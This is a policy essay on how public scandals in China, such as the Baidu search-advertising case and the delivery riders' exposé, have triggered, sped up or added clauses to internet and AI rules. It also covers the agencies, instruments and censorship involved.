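# How scandals shape Chinese internet and AI rules, and what this suggests about frontier AI

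## Who makes China's internet rules, and when a scandal can be said to cause one

China regulates the internet and artificial intelligence mostly through rules that government agencies write, and less through laws that its legislature passes. The agencies have often acted soon after a scandal, meaning a harm blamed on a company or technology that draws wide public condemnation. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, the China analyst Matt Sheehan (2024) describes a college student who died in 2016 after bogus medical treatment that he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. The death caused a public uproar, and new rules on search advertising came out the same year. Scandals over delivery apps and face-swapping software also preceded new rules. It is hard to tell from timing alone whether a scandal caused a rule, because many people shape a Chinese rule and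 its history often begins long before the public sees a draft.

### The agencies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and has led most Chinese AI rulemaking. It grew out of the propaganda system. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), the State Council, China's cabinet, created its predecessor in May 2011 to manage online content and news. In August 2014 the State Council gave the reorganised body authority to regulate online content and enforce the rules. Since 2018 the CAC has formally been under the Communist Party's Central Committee, as "a single institution with two nameplates", one for the party and one for the state. Its director in 2022 was also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department.

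Under its party name, the CAC runs the office of a cybersecurity commission that Xi Jinping chairs. This gives the CAC a direct line to the top leadership and more political weight than an ordinary ministry, according to Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese digital policy at Leiden University (interviewed in Kuo, 2023, *In a League of Its Own*). Xi appears to have left the details of AI rules to others. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) infers this from the absence of the usual state media reports crediting him. The CAC has authority over TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that writes the technical tests behind AI rules. The CAC leaves most enforcement to local offices of uneven ability and decides only the biggest cases itself, such as the 8 billion yuan fine it imposed on the ride-hailing company Didi in 2022.

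Other agencies also have a role in regulating the internet. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises a technical think tank whose experts the CAC borrows. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police. Creemers describes years of turf conflict between this ministry and the CAC over data protection, during which few regulations came out. The State Administration for Market Regulation enforces antitrust law. According to the Lowy Institute, the CAC struggled in its early years to rein in better-resourced bodies, including the police and propaganda departments.

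When these agencies' powers overlap on a matter, Article 92 of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in the text published by China Daily, requires them to either write a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation. Rules from different departments have equal rank, and the State Council settles conflicts between them. Signing jointly also gives each agency a stake in enforcing the rule.

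### The ladder of instruments

Regulators can choose among instruments that differ greatly in speed and legal force.

| Instrument | Who issues it | How binding it is | How fast it can be made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summons (*yuetan*) | The CAC, a local office or another regulator | Creates no general duty; managers hear criticism and demands for change | Days |
| Rectification order | The regulator handling the case | Binds the company concerned, usually with a deadline | Days or weeks |
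| Guiding opinions | One or more agencies, sometimes with party bodies | Not legally enforceable | Weeks or months |
| Technical standard or guide | TC260 and other standards bodies | Not law in itself, but regulators can test companies against it | Months to draft; can apply on the day of issue |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries or agencies | Binding, below State Council regulations and laws | Three to ten months from public draft to final text in recent AI cases |
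| State Council regulation | The State Council, over the premier's signature | Binding, above departmental rules | Variable, with a fast track since July 2026 |
| National law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding, above everything but the constitution | Usually years |

A summons can change a product within days. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch called in managers of Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm picked stories for each reader, and lectured them about vulgar content. Two days later, Sheehan reports, Toutiao closed its social news channel and made a channel of party-approved news the default. Regulators were still unhappy, and the following April the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. None of these steps needed a new rule. Formal penalties take longer. WilmerHale's *China’s CAC Promulgates Administrative Law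 Enforcement Procedures* (2023) describes a process that runs from opening a case through investigation and hearing to a decision and its execution.

Guiding opinions have no legal force, but they show companies what regulators expect. In July 2021, for example, seven agencies told food delivery platforms to set delivery times with a moderate algorithm instead of "the strictest algorithm". Standards turn a vague duty into a test with a pass mark. They gain force when regulators require a model to pass before accepting it into the algorithm registry, the CAC system where providers file information about their algorithms and models.

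Most of the rules that matter for AI are departmental rules. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, these may only carry out laws or State Council decisions, and a department may not add to anyone's obligations without such a basis. This is why a CAC rule opens with a list of the laws it is based on. The legal standing of the CAC's rules is less clear than that of a ministry's, because the CAC is not formally a State Council department. DigiChina points out that the 2021 privacy law uses the phrase "CAC provisions" where other laws would say "departmental rules". The CAC still publishes its rules as departmental rules.

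Regulators can make rules quickly. The rule on recommendation algorithms, software that selects or assigns content, goods or work for each user, was published as a draft in August 2021 and signed that December. The rule on deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for AI-generated or altered media, took ten months in 2022. The CAC published draft rules for chatbots on 11 April 2023. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2023) dates the final measures, from the CAC and six other departments, to 13 July. The rules on human-like AI companions took three and a half months, from 27 December 2025 to 10 April 2026, and came into force that July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

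Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026) describes a State Council fast track, in force since 1 July 2026, for regulations that the party and state urgently need and the public eagerly awaits. These regulations must also be limited in scope and free of significant disputes among the parties concerned. According to the Justice Ministry's explanation, which Zhang (2026) reported in the *People's Daily*, the fast track draws on earlier experience of prioritising urgent legislation. Public demand is thus a recognised reason for moving quickly, but a regulation that the CAC and the industry ministry seriously disagreed about would not qualify, however much the public wanted it.

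National laws normally need three readings in the Standing Committee. Two are enough when there is broad consensus, and one is enough in an emergency or for a narrow bill or amendment that hardly anyone opposes. The process is usually slow. The CAC was working on amendments to the Cybersecurity Law by September 2022, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, but the Standing Committee passed them only in October 2025. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a draft AI law. China still had no national AI law in November 2026, though the planning agency promised to speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Legislators can add a clause to a bill already under discussion much faster. In April 2019, two months after a face-swapped television clip went viral, a legislative subcommittee announced a ban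 on faking a person's likeness as part of a civil code it was already revising.

### How a rule gets drafted

For each rule, one of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus leads the drafting. The final text does not name the bureau, but the address for public comments suggests which one it was. Sheehan infers from these addresses that the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law drafted both the recommendation algorithm and the deep synthesis rules. The notice for the AI companion rules, reprinted in Huanqiu's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), directed letters to the Network Management Technology Bureau.

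The CAC knows a lot about controlling content but less about the technical side of AI, so the lead bureau relies on outside experts. It may consult more than a hundred of them from universities, think tanks and companies on a single rule, and ask some to write passages. The draft then goes to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries, and then to the public. State Council procedures generally set a 30-day comment period, except for drafts that must stay secret, according to The Regulatory Review's *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (2018). The CAC has sometimes allowed less time. The bureau then revises the text and sends it to the ministries again, and the agencies that agree to do so co-sign the final version.

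Each round gives someone a chance to add a clause that has little to do with the rule's original purpose. The final version of the recommendation algorithm rule included a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition that was not in the draft. The market regulator had become a signatory between the two versions, and Sheehan thinks it probably asked for the ban.

Much of the work on a rule happens before a draft is published. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a committee on AI and online content, whose first topics included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee put both on a list of subjects for regulation. The CAC published its draft on recommendation algorithms in August 2021 and its draft on deep synthesis in January 2022.

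### Three roles for a scandal

A scandal can trigger a rule that no agency was preparing, speed up one already in draft, or add clauses to one that was under way for other reasons. If scandals mainly trigger rules, what China regulates next depends largely on the next scandal, but if they mainly add clauses, the topics that agencies are already studying are a better predictor.

A draft or plan that predates a scandal is the best evidence that the scandal did not trigger the rule. The CAC's committee was studying recommendation algorithms in 2019, before the magazine exposé of September 2020 on how delivery apps' algorithms endangered riders. The exposé therefore cannot have started the rule, though it may have contributed to it. The lack of a published draft before a scandal is weaker evidence that the scandal did trigger the rule, because early drafts circulate in private and officials may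 already have been writing one.

Timing alone is weak evidence that a scandal caused a rule, because Chinese agencies publish so much. For May 2026, Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026) lists a consultation on security labels for internet-connected cameras, a TC260 guide to AI ethics, eight technical documents on connecting AI agents, and a five-agency rule on distributing online content. Some official document would have followed almost any internet scandal that April within weeks. A short gap is better evidence when the rule also looks hasty. The face-swapping app Zao became hugely popular and then controversial in August 2019, and in November the CAC and two other agencies issued a vaguely worded rule on online audio and video that covered deepfakes. Sheehan judges it "likely a slapdash response" to the outcry. But the committee had been looking at deepfakes since earlier that year, so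 Zao may have sped up a rule rather than prompted it.

Speeding up a rule is the hardest role to demonstrate for a scandal, because it requires some idea of how long the rule would have taken anyway. Recent rules are a poor baseline. The deep synthesis rules took ten months from draft to signature, while the chatbot measures took three. The sudden popularity of ChatGPT drove the chatbot measures, with no comparable scandal in China.

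The wording of an added clause can help show whether a scandal prompted it. Article 20 of the recommendation algorithm rule requires platforms that schedule work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. This closely matches the problems raised in the exposé and has no obvious connection with the CAC's usual business of policing content. However, the wording does not show how public anger reached the CAC. The State Council had called in July 2021 for delivery platforms to improve their algorithms, so the anger may have reached the CAC partly through labour policy made above it.

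Drafters' testimony is the most direct evidence of motive. Advisers who worked on the rule told Sheehan that the exposé and the outcry prompted the worker provisions. They were unnamed and spoke after the event, and the CAC likes to appear responsive. Its website, for example, reposted an analysis that praised the 2019 audiovisual rule for meeting "the urgent demands of the broad masses of people". Still, the advisers' account fits both the text and the sequence of events, so the riders' case is a well-supported example of a scandal adding clauses. Sheehan lists the worker article among changes made after the August 2021 draft but elsewhere places it in that draft. Either way, it came after the exposé and after work on the rule had begun.

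### Incidents that never become scandals

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, whether or not the public learns of it. Many incidents produce no scandal. Before September 2020, delivery riders had died in traffic, and sociologists had spent years documenting their conditions. Riders had also gone on strike in growing numbers, and police often detained the leaders. The agencies issued rules on delivery algorithms only after a magazine article made the subject a national argument. The face-swapped television clip of 2019 injured nobody, but it drew a legislative response within two months.

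Regulators can also learn of a problem and keep it quiet. Shortly after opening its review of Didi in 2021, the CAC began security reviews of two other companies. DigiChina found that it apparently finished both without any announcement. The public learned only from the companies' own short statements that they had corrected unspecified security problems. Those reviews did not concern AI accidents, but nothing in the procedure would prevent the CAC from handling one the same way. The CAC also monitors and censors online discussion. Sheehan says this job makes it sensitive to public outcry, but the job also gives it the means to stop an outcry from spreading.

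## How a harm becomes a scandal that regulators answer

A harm becomes a scandal when someone describes it in public and many others share the account. The first account may come from a victim, such as Wei Zexi, the student whose death preceded the 2016 rules on search advertising. Shortly before he died, he complained online that he had trusted a hospital because it came top of Baidu's results. The account may also come from a journalist, as with the magazine exposé on delivery riders. Party media then comment on it, and an agency announces an investigation or demands changes. The order of these steps varies, and censors can stop the process at any stage.

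### From a post to an official statement

The harm and the scandal can be weeks apart. Wei died on 12 April 2016, but the story broke only in May, as a source pointed out in Radio Free Asia's *China Bans Further Reporting on Chain of Medical Businesses* (2016). The CAC then responded quickly, announcing on 2 May that it would investigate Baidu.

Anger can also spread within hours. Police in Wuhan had reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for warning others about a new disease, later named COVID-19. He died of it early on 7 February 2020. Less than 90 minutes later, the hashtag "I want freedom of speech" was trending on the social network Weibo with nearly 2 million posts, which were gone by sunrise, according to WNYC's *Critics Say China Has Suppressed And Censored Information In Coronavirus Outbreak*.

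Officials and companies read commentary in party media as a guide to what the leadership wants. Sheehan writes that it can lead lower-level regulators to look into a problem and businesses to pull out of an industry. Some articles explain an existing policy, while others, including those about the news app Toutiao, help prepare for a new one. In December 2016 Toutiao's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app needed no editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. Later that month the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied in an editorial that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website ran three articles on consecutive days attacking recommendation algorithms, the last of which called on the government to improve its regulations. The Beijing CAC summoned Toutiao's managers that December.

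The party press led the criticism of Toutiao. The app did have problems with vulgar content and misleading medical advertisements, but in Sheehan's account the party's main worry was that an algorithm now chose which news people saw. A burst of critical articles is therefore good evidence that some officials want action but poor evidence of public anger.

Other officials may want something different. In the first weeks of the epidemic, state media called on the police to explain the charges against people accused of spreading rumours, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's state media calls for police to explain charges brought against 'rumour-mongers'*. Even so, the CAC ordered app stores to remove a ByteDance video app for "spreading panic". It also put Weibo's owner and other companies under special supervision.

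Agencies issue public statements partly as a bureaucratic routine. *Chinese government calls for effective response to public* (China's State Council, 2016) describes a document requiring government bodies to hold a news conference within 24 hours of a serious emergency and to respond to other public concerns within 48 hours. Under the full text, dated 30 July (China's State Council, 2016), these responses count in performance assessments, and superiors can summon offices that stay passive.

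People's Daily Online counted more than 600 cases of public concern between January and November 2016 (Zhejiang Online, 2017). Government bodies responded in 87% of them, and in 73% they did so within 48 hours. Most of that period came before the State Council's document, so the count cannot show the document's effect. It also measures only statements, which an agency can make without changing any rule.

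### Why the CAC notices anger early

The CAC's local offices continuously watch online discussion as part of their censorship work. ProPublica's *Leaked Documents Show How China’s Army of Paid Internet Trolls Helped Censor the Coronavirus*, a joint investigation with the *New York Times*, drew on more than 3,200 directives and 1,800 memos and other files from the CAC's offices in Hangzhou. During the epidemic, propaganda workers there wrote reports around the clock. One district claimed to have 1,500 "cybersoldiers" monitoring closed groups on the messaging app WeChat, where people may complain before anyone posts publicly. Later the offices went back to reporting on grievances far too small to count as scandals, such as noisy construction and a flooded train station.

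Many other state bodies pay for monitoring. ChinaFile's *Message Control* analysed some 3,100 procurement notices from 2007 to August 2020. In one, the propaganda department of Jiayuguan, a north-western city, sought software and a team of analysts for the local CAC office because negative comment about the city was growing "by the day". The buyers also included hospitals, courts, tax offices and traffic police. In Beijing alone, about 40 party and state offices each sought their own system.

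The leadership does not hear everything. Government offices rarely share data, and local officials can protect their jobs by keeping bad news from their superiors. But ChinaFile found that a company owned by the state news agency Xinhua sells a service that lets local officials report major incidents directly to the central authorities. It is unclear how often such reports reach the people who draft national rules. A local office may know about a problem for months before the CAC's headquarters has any reason to act on it.

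### Why an unelected government responds

Officials who face no competitive election may still answer complaints because they fear protest or their superiors. *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2016) tested these explanations in an experiment on Chinese county governments. The researchers posted a request on the web forums of 2,103 counties, in the name of a man who had lost his job and wanted help obtaining *dibao*, a minimum income payment. Each county received one of four versions, assigned at random within each prefecture, the tier of government above the county. The first was the plain request. In the second, the man added that people around him had the same problem, and that they would work out what to do together if the county could not help. In the third, he added that he would have to report the matter to higher officials, and in the fourth, that he was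 a loyal, long-standing party member.

| Sentence added to the request | Counties | Any reply | Reply that anyone could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 519 | 32% | 21% |
| Hint of collective action | 525 | 10 points higher | 11 points higher |
| Threat to tell superiors | 531 | 8 points higher | 5 points higher (not significant) |
| Claim of party loyalty | 528 | 4 points higher (not significant) | 4 points higher (not significant) |

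The hint of collective action raised the reply rate by about a third, although most people who commented on the design had expected it to be too mild to have a detectable effect. The threat to tell superiors raised it almost as much, and the difference could easily be chance. The two differed more in how openly counties replied, although the threat to tell superiors also raised public replies significantly once the researchers controlled for region and county characteristics. Chen and colleagues suggest that a public answer is an efficient way to calm a group with a shared complaint, while a private one stops bad news from reaching superiors. The experiment cannot fully separate officials' fear of protest from their fear of superiors, because a protest can also damage an official's standing with superiors.

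These results are limited evidence about national rulemaking. A rule takes agencies months of negotiation and imposes costs on companies, while a clerk can write a reply in a few minutes. The man asked for a benefit that already existed, and the researchers measured replies without checking whether any county went on to help. Unlike a county, the CAC answers to the top leadership, and a citizen cannot easily threaten to complain to its superiors.

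Chen and colleagues propose that higher authorities use citizens' complaints to check on subordinates they cannot easily observe. A national scandal could similarly show the leadership that a regulator has missed something, and give the regulator a reason to be seen acting. This would help explain why a content regulator with no labour mandate wrote protections for delivery riders. But this is an inference, because the experiment tested requests for welfare and not scandals.

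### Which discussions censors remove

A government that answers complaints may also delete them. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) tracked deletions on 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011. Its system downloaded posts, usually before censors reached them, then revisited each page to see whether the post had disappeared. The study collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors removed about 13% of posts overall, mostly within a day.

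The researchers found 87 bursts of discussion and matched each to a real event. For each burst, they took the share of posts that censors deleted and subtracted the share deleted on the same topic at other times. The average difference was 27 percentage points for events with "collective action potential", meaning events that involved protests or crowds outside the internet, people who had organised protests before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests. The difference was −1 point for government policies and −4 points for other news. For events with collective action potential, censors deleted posts that supported the government as well as posts that criticised it.

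One heavily censored case was lead poisoning in Jiangsu province, where residents blamed a company's battery factories for making children ill and villagers gathered at a factory to demand answers. Rising food prices affected far more people but were among the least censored subjects. This suggests that people can safely express anger at a company until those affected start to organise.

The data predate the CAC and exclude short posts like those on Weibo. They also leave out keyword blocking, arrests and whatever people were too afraid to write. King and colleagues studied only what censors deleted, so their results do not show whether the government later dealt with the underlying problem, and a heavily censored scandal could still lead to a rule.

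*Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts King and colleagues' collective action theory of censorship with Tai's (2014) view that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens the regime's legitimacy. If a state body is at fault in a scandal but protest is unlikely, the collective action theory implies that most of the discussion should survive, whereas Tai's view implies that censors will remove it.

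### Reform and repression in the same case

In the Baidu affair, officials answered the scandal and restricted discussion of it in the same week. On 5 May 2016 the health ministry banned hospitals from outsourcing medical procedures. By then, Radio Free Asia reported, the propaganda authorities had stopped state media from following up the story. Under a leaked order, which Radio Free Asia attributed to the party's propaganda department, local websites had to delete information about the inner workings of a network of private medical businesses from the city of Putian. This network ran the department that treated Wei. The order also covered posts about military and armed police hospitals that "incite or call to action". An unnamed source close to military propaganda work said the CAC had issued its own ban on online reporting. If so, the CAC was investigating Baidu while also suppressing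 coverage of the hospital Baidu had advertised.

The hospital belonged to the People's Armed Police. In Independent Chinese PEN Center's *China Curbs Baidu Amid Growing Calls For Better Healthcare Regulation*, a former doctor says that neither the local government nor the health ministry had authority over it. The health ministry and the Central Military Commission still announced an investigation, and the authorities later disciplined several hospital officials. The state acted against both the company and the hospital, but wanted much less public discussion of the hospital.

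In the riders' case, China promised better conditions and arrested a man who had campaigned for them. Chen Guojiang, a Beijing delivery worker, ran a network of 16 WeChat groups with 14,000 members, according to Global Voices' *China pledges to improve conditions of delivery workers* (2021). Police had already detained him for 26 days over an earlier strike. In early 2021 he posted a video showing how the delivery platform Ele.me stopped assigning orders to riders who were about to reach their target for a holiday bonus.

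Beijing police detained Chen on 25 February, five months after the magazine exposé and five months before seven agencies told platforms to relax their delivery times. They raided the flat he shared with other riders and also took four of them, according to Labor Notes' *China: Leader of Delivery Riders Alliance Detained*. He first saw his lawyer nearly a month later, according to China Labour Bulletin's *Food delivery worker activist accused of “picking quarrels”* (2021). The main accusation was "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague charge the authorities often use against activists. His lawyer told the South China Morning Post that Chen was also accused of credit card fraud and obstructing pandemic controls.

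The CAC and three other agencies signed the recommendation algorithm rule, with its protections for workers, on 31 December 2021. Chen was apparently free the following month, though the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Worker Rights* (2022) could not establish the circumstances. There is no evidence that the police and the CAC coordinated, and different parts of the state may have been doing their usual jobs. The outcome fits the pattern that King and colleagues found, in which the state tolerates complaints but not organising. It also hindered regulation in practice, because Chen's video contained the kind of detail about a platform's behaviour that inspectors would need to enforce a rule on scheduling algorithms.

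### Scandals that brought no matching rule

Li Wenliang's death caused one of the largest outbursts of anger on the Chinese internet, and the CAC treated it mainly as a problem of control. ProPublica reports that the agency ordered news sites not to send alerts about his death and social platforms to remove his name gradually from lists of trending topics. It also told local offices to watch for posts with pictures of candles. Paid commenters, told to be "sleek and silent", steered discussion elsewhere. Police also detained several people who had formed groups to archive deleted posts.

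As a concession, the government sent investigators to Wuhan, and the city's police withdrew Li's reprimand that March. But no rule granted the freedom of speech that users had demanded with the hashtag, and later changes to health law dealt with the narrower question of how people report outbreaks. In March the Hangzhou CAC told its branches to inspect local websites daily under new national rules for internet platforms, probably the content rules that the CAC had issued in December 2019, before Li died.

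In June 2022 a group of men beat several women at a restaurant in Tangshan, Hebei province, and footage of the attack shocked the country. The provincial authorities then moved against what they called fake news. A journalist quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China's Hebei province moves to suppress media reporting* thought the authorities wanted to frighten the media out of follow-up reporting. Courts jailed the attackers. The national legislature passed a revised women's rights law that October, but it had published a draft the previous December, so the beatings did not start that reform. They may have influenced the final text, so Tangshan is a less certain example than Li's death.

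The 2022 leak of a Shanghai police database was a state body's failure in an area the CAC regulates. That summer an anonymous seller advertised police records that supposedly covered a billion people. Weibo blocked related hashtags, and the authorities did not publicly confirm the leak. Later, in July, the CAC fined Didi for mishandling personal data. The State Council issued regulations on network data security in 2024, but the CAC had published a draft in November 2021, before the leak. There was no obvious prospect of street protest over the database, so the censorship fits Tai's explanation better than King and colleagues'.

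### What separates answered from unanswered scandals

The clearest difference is whom the public blamed. In the Baidu and delivery platform cases it blamed companies, and regulators could take its side against them. The anger over Li and the Shanghai database was directed at the police. This comparison rests on a few famous cases and leaves out scandals that censors stopped before they became widely known, so the true share of scandals that go unanswered is probably higher than it is among the well-known ones.

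The authorities do not always tolerate complaints that blame a company, as the lead poisoning case shows. Reform can also follow organised protest, since riders had been striking for years and still got new protections. Organising seems to affect what happens to the organisers and to online discussion more than whether a rule follows.

A scandal is also more likely to lead to rules when the public wants the state to do more of what it already does, because officials can meet the demand without giving up control. Requiring gentler delivery schedules and clearer labels on advertisements gave agencies more power over companies, whereas a right to speak freely about an epidemic would have taken power away from the CAC.

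## A patient's death and the search advertising rules of 2016

The Baidu affair went from news reports to national rules in eight weeks, which makes it the clearest case of a fast official response to a scandal. Wei Zexi, a computer science student, learned in 2014 that he had synovial sarcoma, a rare soft-tissue cancer. His family searched for treatments on Baidu, and a paid listing led them to the Second Hospital of the Beijing Armed Police Corps. According to *Whom to Trust When Sick?* (Li, 2016), a doctor there told them that immunotherapy had a very high chance of saving Wei and that the hospital was working with Stanford University. The Stanford claim was a lie. The family went deep into debt to pay more than 200,000 yuan (about $31,000) for a treatment that did not work. The health ministry, then called the National Health and Family Planning Commission, later said that such therapy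 was still at the research stage and that hospitals should not be using it on patients.

Baidu sold places in its search results by auction. Advertisers paid for each click, and a higher bid moved a link up the page. Baidu labelled these links "promotion", but critics found the label unclear, and paid links could fill a whole page. Search services brought in nearly 84% of Baidu's revenue in 2015, according to *Chinese search giant's model 'misleading'* (Davis, 2016). Analysts cited by Reuters (2017) estimated that healthcare made up 20–30% of search revenue. Baidu therefore had a strong reason not to look too closely at the hospitals that bought its listings.

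### Twelve weeks from the death to the second rule

In February 2016 Wei accused Baidu of "doing evil" in a post on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. After his death, Chinese media took up the story around 30 April, according to what Baidu (2016) told its investors. Officials then acted quickly.

| Date in 2016 | Step | Days since the previous step | Days since the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | Wei dies | – | 0 |
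| About 30 April | Chinese media report the case | 18 | 18 |
| 2 May | Three agencies send investigators to Baidu | 2 | 20 |
| 9 May | The agencies publish their findings and order changes | 7 | 27 |
| 25 June | The CAC publishes rules on search services, in force from 1 August | 47 | 74 |
| 4 July | The advertising regulator signs measures on internet advertising, in force from 1 September | 9 | 83 |

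The three agencies were the CAC, the health ministry and the State Administration for Industry and Commerce (SAIC), which regulated advertising at the time. SAIC dated its measures 4 July but released them on 8 July, according to an interview with one of its officials on Zhejiang Online.

The search rules came 47 days after the order. This is the most striking interval, since even the chatbot measures of 2023 took three months to go from draft to final text. But the search rules are short, with only 13 articles, and the CAC had just spent a week inside the company that dominated the market.

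### What Baidu had to do, and what it offered

The investigators concluded that Baidu's results had influenced Wei's choice of treatment. According to Xinhua's *Baidu's objectivity compromised by profit model* (2016), they also found that Baidu relied too heavily on payment when ranking results and did not label paid links clearly. The order applied only to Baidu, while the two later rules covered the whole industry.

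| Subject | Order to Baidu, 9 May | CAC search rules, 25 June | SAIC advertising measures, 4 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Mark paid results clearly and warn users of the risks | Mark each paid result and set it apart from ordinary ones | Mark paid results with the word "advertisement" and set them apart |
| Number of paid results | At most 30% of each page | Companies must set a maximum share; no figure given | No provision |
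| Ranking | Make credibility and reputation major factors by 31 May | Results must be "objective, fair and authoritative" | No provision |
| Checks on advertisers | Stop promoting medical institutions that lack official approval | Check clients' credentials | Check identity, documents and content; no medical advertisement without prior official review |
| Compensation | Set up a system to compensate users harmed by misleading listings | Compensate users for harm, as the law requires | No provision |
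| Removal of negative content | None reported | No improper profit from cutting links or showing false results | No provision |

News reports at the time mixed up Baidu's obligations and its voluntary promises. Davis, for instance, listed the 30% limit among Baidu's pledges, although the regulators had imposed it. The regulators also required a compensation system but set no amount, and Baidu itself added the fund of 1 billion yuan for defrauded users. Baidu also offered to work with the health ministry and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences on better medical information. At the military's request, it agreed to stop all advertising in the name of the army and the armed police.

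The search rules did not include the 30% figure. Zhu Wei (2016), a media law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, argued that regulators should apply the rules together with the order and hold every search company to both. Regulators seem to have done something like this. The economist Li Shijie (2022) writes that Chinese search engines capped the number of paid results because regulators required it.

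Ranking by reputation was the weakest of the remedies. In Cao and Meng (2016), *Baidu ordered to overhaul its healthcare ads*, the analyst Tian Hou warned that treatment at a well-regarded hospital could still hurt patients. Wei's case supports this. His hospital held the highest grade in the national classification, so a ranking based on official standing could well have put it near the top.

The two sets of rules also differed in their penalties. The search rules contain no article on penalties, while the advertising measures refer to the fines in the Advertising Law, under which a company that ran an unlabelled advertisement could be fined up to 100,000 yuan. By comparison, Baidu's online marketing revenue in the last quarter of 2016 was about 16 billion yuan.

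### Clauses with no connection to the death

Much of the CAC's rule concerns censorship. In DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Search Services Management Regulations* (2016), Articles 7 and 8 bar search companies from showing content that the law prohibits, whether in links, summaries, suggested keywords or related searches. The prohibited content includes political material that the state considers subversive. A company that finds prohibited content must stop showing it, keep records and report it to the CAC. Article 6 requires companies to inspect public information constantly and give the authorities technical support. None of these clauses would have helped Wei, whose complaint was about a hospital's advertisement.

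These bans had long been in place, as Associated Press' *China tells search engines to ID paid results after man died* (2016) noted, but China had never before explicitly regulated paid search results. Yet the CAC official who justified the new rule began with the older concern of rumours, pornography, violence and terrorism in search results, and only then mentioned biased results that misled the public, according to a summary by the law firm Guantao. Independent Chinese PEN Center's *China’s New Search Engine Rules Will Hamper, Not Protect, Web Users* (2016) carried the opposing view in its title.

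The CAC's legal powers partly explain the mixture. Article 1 bases the rule on the CAC's authority over online content, so the agency had to treat a consumer scandal as a content problem. The scandal also gave the agency a popular occasion to restate and extend duties it wanted anyway.

Article 9, on cutting links for improper gain, has a separate history. Xinhua's *China releases search engine regulation following Baidu scandal* (2016) described it as a ban on blocking negative content about advertisers, but Article 9 is broader and mentions neither advertisers nor negative content. Zhu Wei traces it to an existing campaign against firms that delete unwelcome posts for money. China's top court and prosecutors had made this a crime in 2013, and a 2014 judicial interpretation had voided contracts for it. The clause also fits a January 2016 scandal, when Baidu turned out to have sold control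 of online health forums to medical companies. On a forum for people with haemophilia, the buyer deleted comments that questioned its credentials.

### A draft that had been waiting for a year

SAIC had published a draft of its advertising measures on 1 July 2015, nine months before Wei died. The draft already counted paid search results as advertisements and required search engines to identify them clearly (Conventus Law, 2015). Inside Privacy (2015), a law firm's blog, expected the draft to take effect that September together with an amended Advertising Law. Zhu and Cai (2016) write in *China Tightens Regulations on Online Advertisements* that the draft caused a great deal of controversy. The measures came into force on 1 September 2016, a year later than the blog had expected.

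Caixin Global's *New Rules to Govern Online Advertising* (2016) cites an anonymous source who had helped to write the policy. According to this person, complaints from major internet companies had held up publication for months, and the outcry over Wei's death prompted SAIC to go ahead. The source is unnamed, but the account fits the dates. It also suggests that a scandal can speed up a rule by making it much harder for companies to lobby publicly against a draft once people blame one of them for a death. The industry may still have gained from the delay, since the draft would have required online advertising agents and publishers to register with SAIC's local offices and the final text does not.

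The draft mattered because Baidu maintained that its paid listings were not advertisements, which would have put them outside advertising law. Neither the order of 9 May nor the CAC's search rules settled the question. The investigators called the listings a "commercial promotion service", and Zhu Wei points out that the CAC could not reinterpret the Advertising Law in a departmental rule. SAIC's measures finally classified the listings as advertising. This was the most important legal change to come out of the affair, though officials had proposed it before the affair began.

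The case that the scandal triggered the CAC's search rules is stronger. Xinhua, the Associated Press and the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth (2016) all linked the rules to Wei's death, and none mentioned an earlier draft. An unnamed CAC official, quoted in Cao (2016), *Regulations crack down on search engine ads*, cited users' complaints that they could not tell paid listings from free ones.

The rules may instead have come from a speech on internet policy that Xi Jinping gave on 19 April, a week after Wei died but before the press took up his story. Xi said that search companies should not rank results only by how much money they received. Zhu Wei presents the article on paid search as a way of carrying out that speech, and the order of 9 May repeated Xi's point in nearly the same words. The CAC thus had an instruction from Xi as well as public anger to respond to. The speech may explain why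 regulators targeted paid ranking, but it does not explain why investigators arrived at Baidu two days after the press reports.

Earlier scandals over the same practice had produced no such rules. In 2008 state television showed Baidu employees helping unlicensed medical companies get around advertising restrictions, and in 2011 Baidu apologised after another broadcast about fraudulent advertisements. From January 2016, 36 health groups jointly reported the company to SAIC over harmful medical information. Several things had changed by May. A young man had died and left his own account, and the story had reached 370 million people on Weibo within about a week, by a count Li cites. The amended Advertising Law covered the internet for the first time, and SAIC had a draft ready. The scandal strongly influenced when regulators responded, but they could not have moved so fast without the earlier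 work.

### The hospital

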